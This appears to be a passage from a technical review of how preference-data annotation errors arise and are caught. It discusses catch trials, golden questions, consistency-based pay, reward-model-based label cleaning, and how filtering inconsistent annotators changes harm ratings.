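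Asking several people to label the same pair reveals many disagreements that are not errors. When people relabelled Anthropic pairs for Yeh and colleagues, the researchers used their written reasons to help explain the disagreements. They attributed only 2% to plain mislabelling, 37% to different thresholds for the same fault, 29% to different criteria and 28% to questions of taste. The labels alone would not have distinguished these causes.

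Reasons are most useful if annotators write them before they click. In Wu's experiment, people readily justified choices they had never made, so annotators who write their reasons afterwards may justify whatever choice the screen shows.

### Measures built into the interface

An undo button helps annotators fix slips they notice right away. A confirmation screen can catch slips they miss, but annotators who must confirm thousands of routine choices will probably start approving them without checking. Developers might do better to show the screen only for suspicious labels.

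Randomising which response appears on the left stops some errors from forming a pattern, though it doesn't prevent them. If a newer model's answers always appeared on the left, an annotator who always clicked left would teach the reward model to favour the newer model. With random sides, that person's labels are random and favour neither model on average. The sides should also swap when a pair is repeated, because otherwise someone who always clicks left will choose the same response each time and appear consistent.

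Leaving out an "equal" button can make careful annotators look careless. Suppose an annotator is indifferent on 20% of pairs, the share of no-preference labels that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. If they are forced to choose, they will contradict themselves on half of those pairs when asked again, or 10% of all repeats, without making an error. An annotator who lapses and guesses on 10% of obvious pairs contradicts themselves at almost the same rate, 9.5% of repeats.

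Annotators should have a separate "cannot compare" button, because if someone who can't judge a pair records a tie, training would push the pair's two scores together. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" button as well, so that developers can drop such pairs. Careless annotators can use the extra buttons to avoid comparing the responses, so an answer of "equal" on a catch trial should count as a failure.

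### What ten catch trials can do

Consider an attentive annotator with a lapse rate of λ = 0.1, who gets 5% of obvious catch trials wrong, and a random clicker, who gets half of them wrong. The developer requires at least 9 correct answers out of 10. The chances of passing are

attentive annotator: 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 91.4%

random clicker: (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 1.1%.

This screen removes random clickers well, but it also rejects 8.6% of attentive annotators. If one applicant in ten clicks at random and the rest are attentive, 44% of the people who fail are attentive. Doubling the test to 20 trials with a pass mark of 17 improves both results, with 98.4% of attentive annotators and 0.13% of random clickers passing.

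Ten catch trials are far too few to measure an annotator's lapse rate. Estimating a 5% lapse rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 catch trials.

### Paying for known answers

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose golden questions and tie annotators' pay to their answers. They argue that good golden questions have answers that are certain and look like ordinary work. To find candidates, they take the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that experts then screen them.

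On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model agreed with more than 90% of the existing labels on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. Some of the "known" answers may still be wrong. If 5% of them are, an annotator who never errs has only a 91.4% chance of matching at least 9 out of 10, the same as an attentive annotator who lapses 5% of the time when every known answer is right.

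In a test of the questions, 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, each compared nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the pairs were checks, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks looked like any other pair. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

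| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking checks are better at separating good annotators from poor ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two differences in accuracy, 11.1 and 7.0 points, are only 4.1 points apart, and with so few people and questions, the standard error of that comparison is about five points or more. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

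Another weakness of the checks with instructions is that they test whether annotators read the instruction, not how well they judge responses. In one, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the added sentence tells annotators to select the response that explains how. Anyone who missed the sentence and chose the safer response would fail.

The theoretical part of the work treats annotation as a game between a company and an annotator. The company pays a base wage, estimates the annotator's care from n golden questions, and adds a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The annotator knows the rule and decides how much care to take. If care were fixed, the uncertainty about who deserves the bonus would shrink exponentially as n grew. But annotators who are almost certain to pass will take less care, until the risk of losing the bonus outweighs the effort saved.

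As a result, the company's loss from not being able to observe care directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 divides the loss by about 2.3. The proof assumes that annotators dislike risk, find each further improvement in care at least as hard as the last, and calculate their best response to the pay scheme. It also assumes that care is the only thing they choose, but more care won't improve the labels of someone who has misread the task.

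### Checking annotators against themselves

A golden question needs a right answer, which many pairs lack. Largely the same researchers therefore proposed repeating questions instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use the lapse model and write η = 1 − λ for the share of pairs that an annotator answers carefully. When a pair comes up again, the chance of the same answer is

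1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how unstable careful answers are. At δ = 0 a careful answer always recurs, and at δ = 1 it recurs half the time.

They compared this with having an expert check a sample of labels. For three of four preference datasets, the expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to distinguish a fully careful annotator from a somewhat careless one with reasonable reliability. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows what share of people prefer each response. The number is high because most pairs in those datasets are close, and on close pairs careful answers look much like random ones. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences are clear, the expert would need far fewer checks.

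Repeats avoid this problem if δ is small. Liu and colleagues expect it to be, and set it at 0.02 in their main simulations of pay, but it may be much larger for real people. If the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reflects careful answers, δ is 0.64, and each repeat from an annotator with η = 0.9 carries about a thirtieth of the information it would carry if δ were 0.02. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar instability in ratings. When people rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

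The size of δ depends on why labels vary. If labels vary only because annotators have different but fixed tastes, a careful annotator will give the same answer when a pair is repeated. If each annotator's judgment varies randomly from one comparison to the next, as in Thurstone's account, even careful annotators will often reverse themselves on close pairs. Repeating clear pairs is safer under either account, though an expert could check those cheaply too.

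The formula also treats δ as a fixed number, although annotators can lapse on the second answer as well as the first. An annotator who lapses on 10% of clear pairs each time will repeat 90.5% of their answers. A developer who enters 90.5% into the formula with δ = 0 gets a lapse rate of 19%, nearly twice the true rate.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of paying for consistency. The company's loss again shrinks as 1/√(n log n) with a bonus for passing a threshold. It shrinks as 1/n when pay rises in proportion to the share of repeated answers, so four times as many repeats cut the loss to a quarter. They prove that no other contract achieves a faster rate.

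However, annotators could easily exploit a scheme that paid for consistency alone. An annotator who always chose the longer response would agree with themselves every time and collect the full amount. The model excludes this strategy by assuming that any careless answer is a coin flip.

### When a label contradicts a wide gap

A developer can also check labels as they arrive against a reward model's estimate of the gap. Suppose the estimate is 6 and the annotator chooses the worse response. Under the lapse model with β = 1 and λ = 0.1, a wrong label arises from a lapse with probability 0.05 and from an honest misjudgement with probability 0.9 × 0.0025. The chance that a lapse caused it is therefore

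0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0022) ≈ 96%.

At a gap of 2, the same calculation gives only 32%.

The 96% figure holds only if the estimate is right. If the reward model puts 3% of these pairs in the wrong order, lapses cause only 63% of the labels that contradict it, and 36% of those labels are correct. Reversing these labels automatically would turn good labels into bad ones, most often on the pairs most useful for training the reward model.

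The calculation also assumes that the annotator understood the task. If one annotator in twenty has the criterion backwards, lapses account for only about 52% of the contradictions, and the reversed annotators' deliberate choices account for about 46%. Checking each annotator's record soon distinguishes the two causes. If the estimates are right, three contradictions in a row on pairs this clear would make it more than 99% likely that the annotator has the criterion backwards.

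Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck any label that every reward model contradicts, which would have been about 7% of labels in the Anthropic data. Annotators should probably not know why they are seeing a pair again, since they may defer to the models. An annotator who repeats the answer either misread the task or was right the first time, and distinguishing the two requires a written reason or an expert.

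### Cleaning the data afterwards

Once the annotators have gone, a developer can only guess which labels they would have changed. In 2024 Yeh and colleagues turned their audit of the Anthropic data into an automatic procedure, Source-Aware Cleaning, which treats labels according to how many of eight reward models agree with them:

- It flips every label that all eight models contradict.
- It removes harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agree with the label, because both responses in such pairs are often bad. These make up about 8% of the dataset.
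- It keeps everything else, including pairs on which tastes differ.

They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. Because that figure includes ties, two equally good models would also score above 50%. The audit had found clear mislabelling in only about half the sampled labels that all eight models contradicted, so flipping every such label probably introduced new errors as well as corrections.

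*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a later benchmark, supports removing labels more than flipping them. It compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, again training Llama 3 8B. Several methods use votes from six public reward models. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers.

| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
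|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip labels that most models contradict | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that all models contradict | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip labels that all models contradict | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing labels by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. Flipping the labels that all models contradict, as Source-Aware Cleaning does, beat removing them on the Anthropic data, but on the other three datasets it did worse than no cleaning.

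Some of these numbers are hard to explain by label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the most suspicious labels roughly halved the score, while removing a larger set that included those labels raised it by a third. Perhaps the scores vary a lot between training runs.

The gains may also have little to do with wrong labels. One of the better methods keeps the 6,000 prompts that cover the most topics and intentions, without using the labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as unreliable, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Removing such a pair helps regardless of which response the annotator chose, but flipping its label doesn't. As Yeh and Li acknowledge, nobody knows the correct labels in these datasets, so the benchmark can't measure how many errors a method catches or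 how many good labels it discards.

### Whose views a filter removes

Filtering out annotators can change what the remaining labels express. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped. The researchers removed the more inconsistent half of the annotators, split at the median, and then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt from the rest.

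The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, since the overall mean lies midway between the means of the two halves.

Ghafouri and colleagues read this as evidence that unstable answers bias the data. In their view, giving people without settled preferences the same weight as people who have them makes the verdicts too lenient. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

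The filter may instead have removed lenient people, whose opinions were as real as anyone else's. This is a serious possibility because the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts, without asking the same question twice. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about weapons 90 and every prompt about fraud 40. Another rates requests for instructions 90 and questions about history 20 on both topics. The first counts as perfectly consistent and the second as no better than random, though each might repeat their own ratings exactly a month later, and the second has arguably thought harder about harm.

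Some of the evidence supports the researchers' interpretation. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter probably did not exclude a particular demographic group. But it may still have excluded people who sincerely take a lenient view of harm, whatever their demographic group. Random clicking is unlikely to explain the whole 13 points. If the careful average were 75, for example, the inconsistent half would have to answer at random on about half of all prompts to lower their average by that much.

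Asking people to rate identical prompts again would help show whether the filter is removing an opinion or noise. It is removing an opinion if the lenient annotators repeat their ratings as reliably as the strict ones, and mostly noise if they contradict themselves much more often. Catch trials could help too, but they would have to include plainly harmless prompts as well as plainly harmful ones, because otherwise someone who rates everything as dangerous would get a perfect score.
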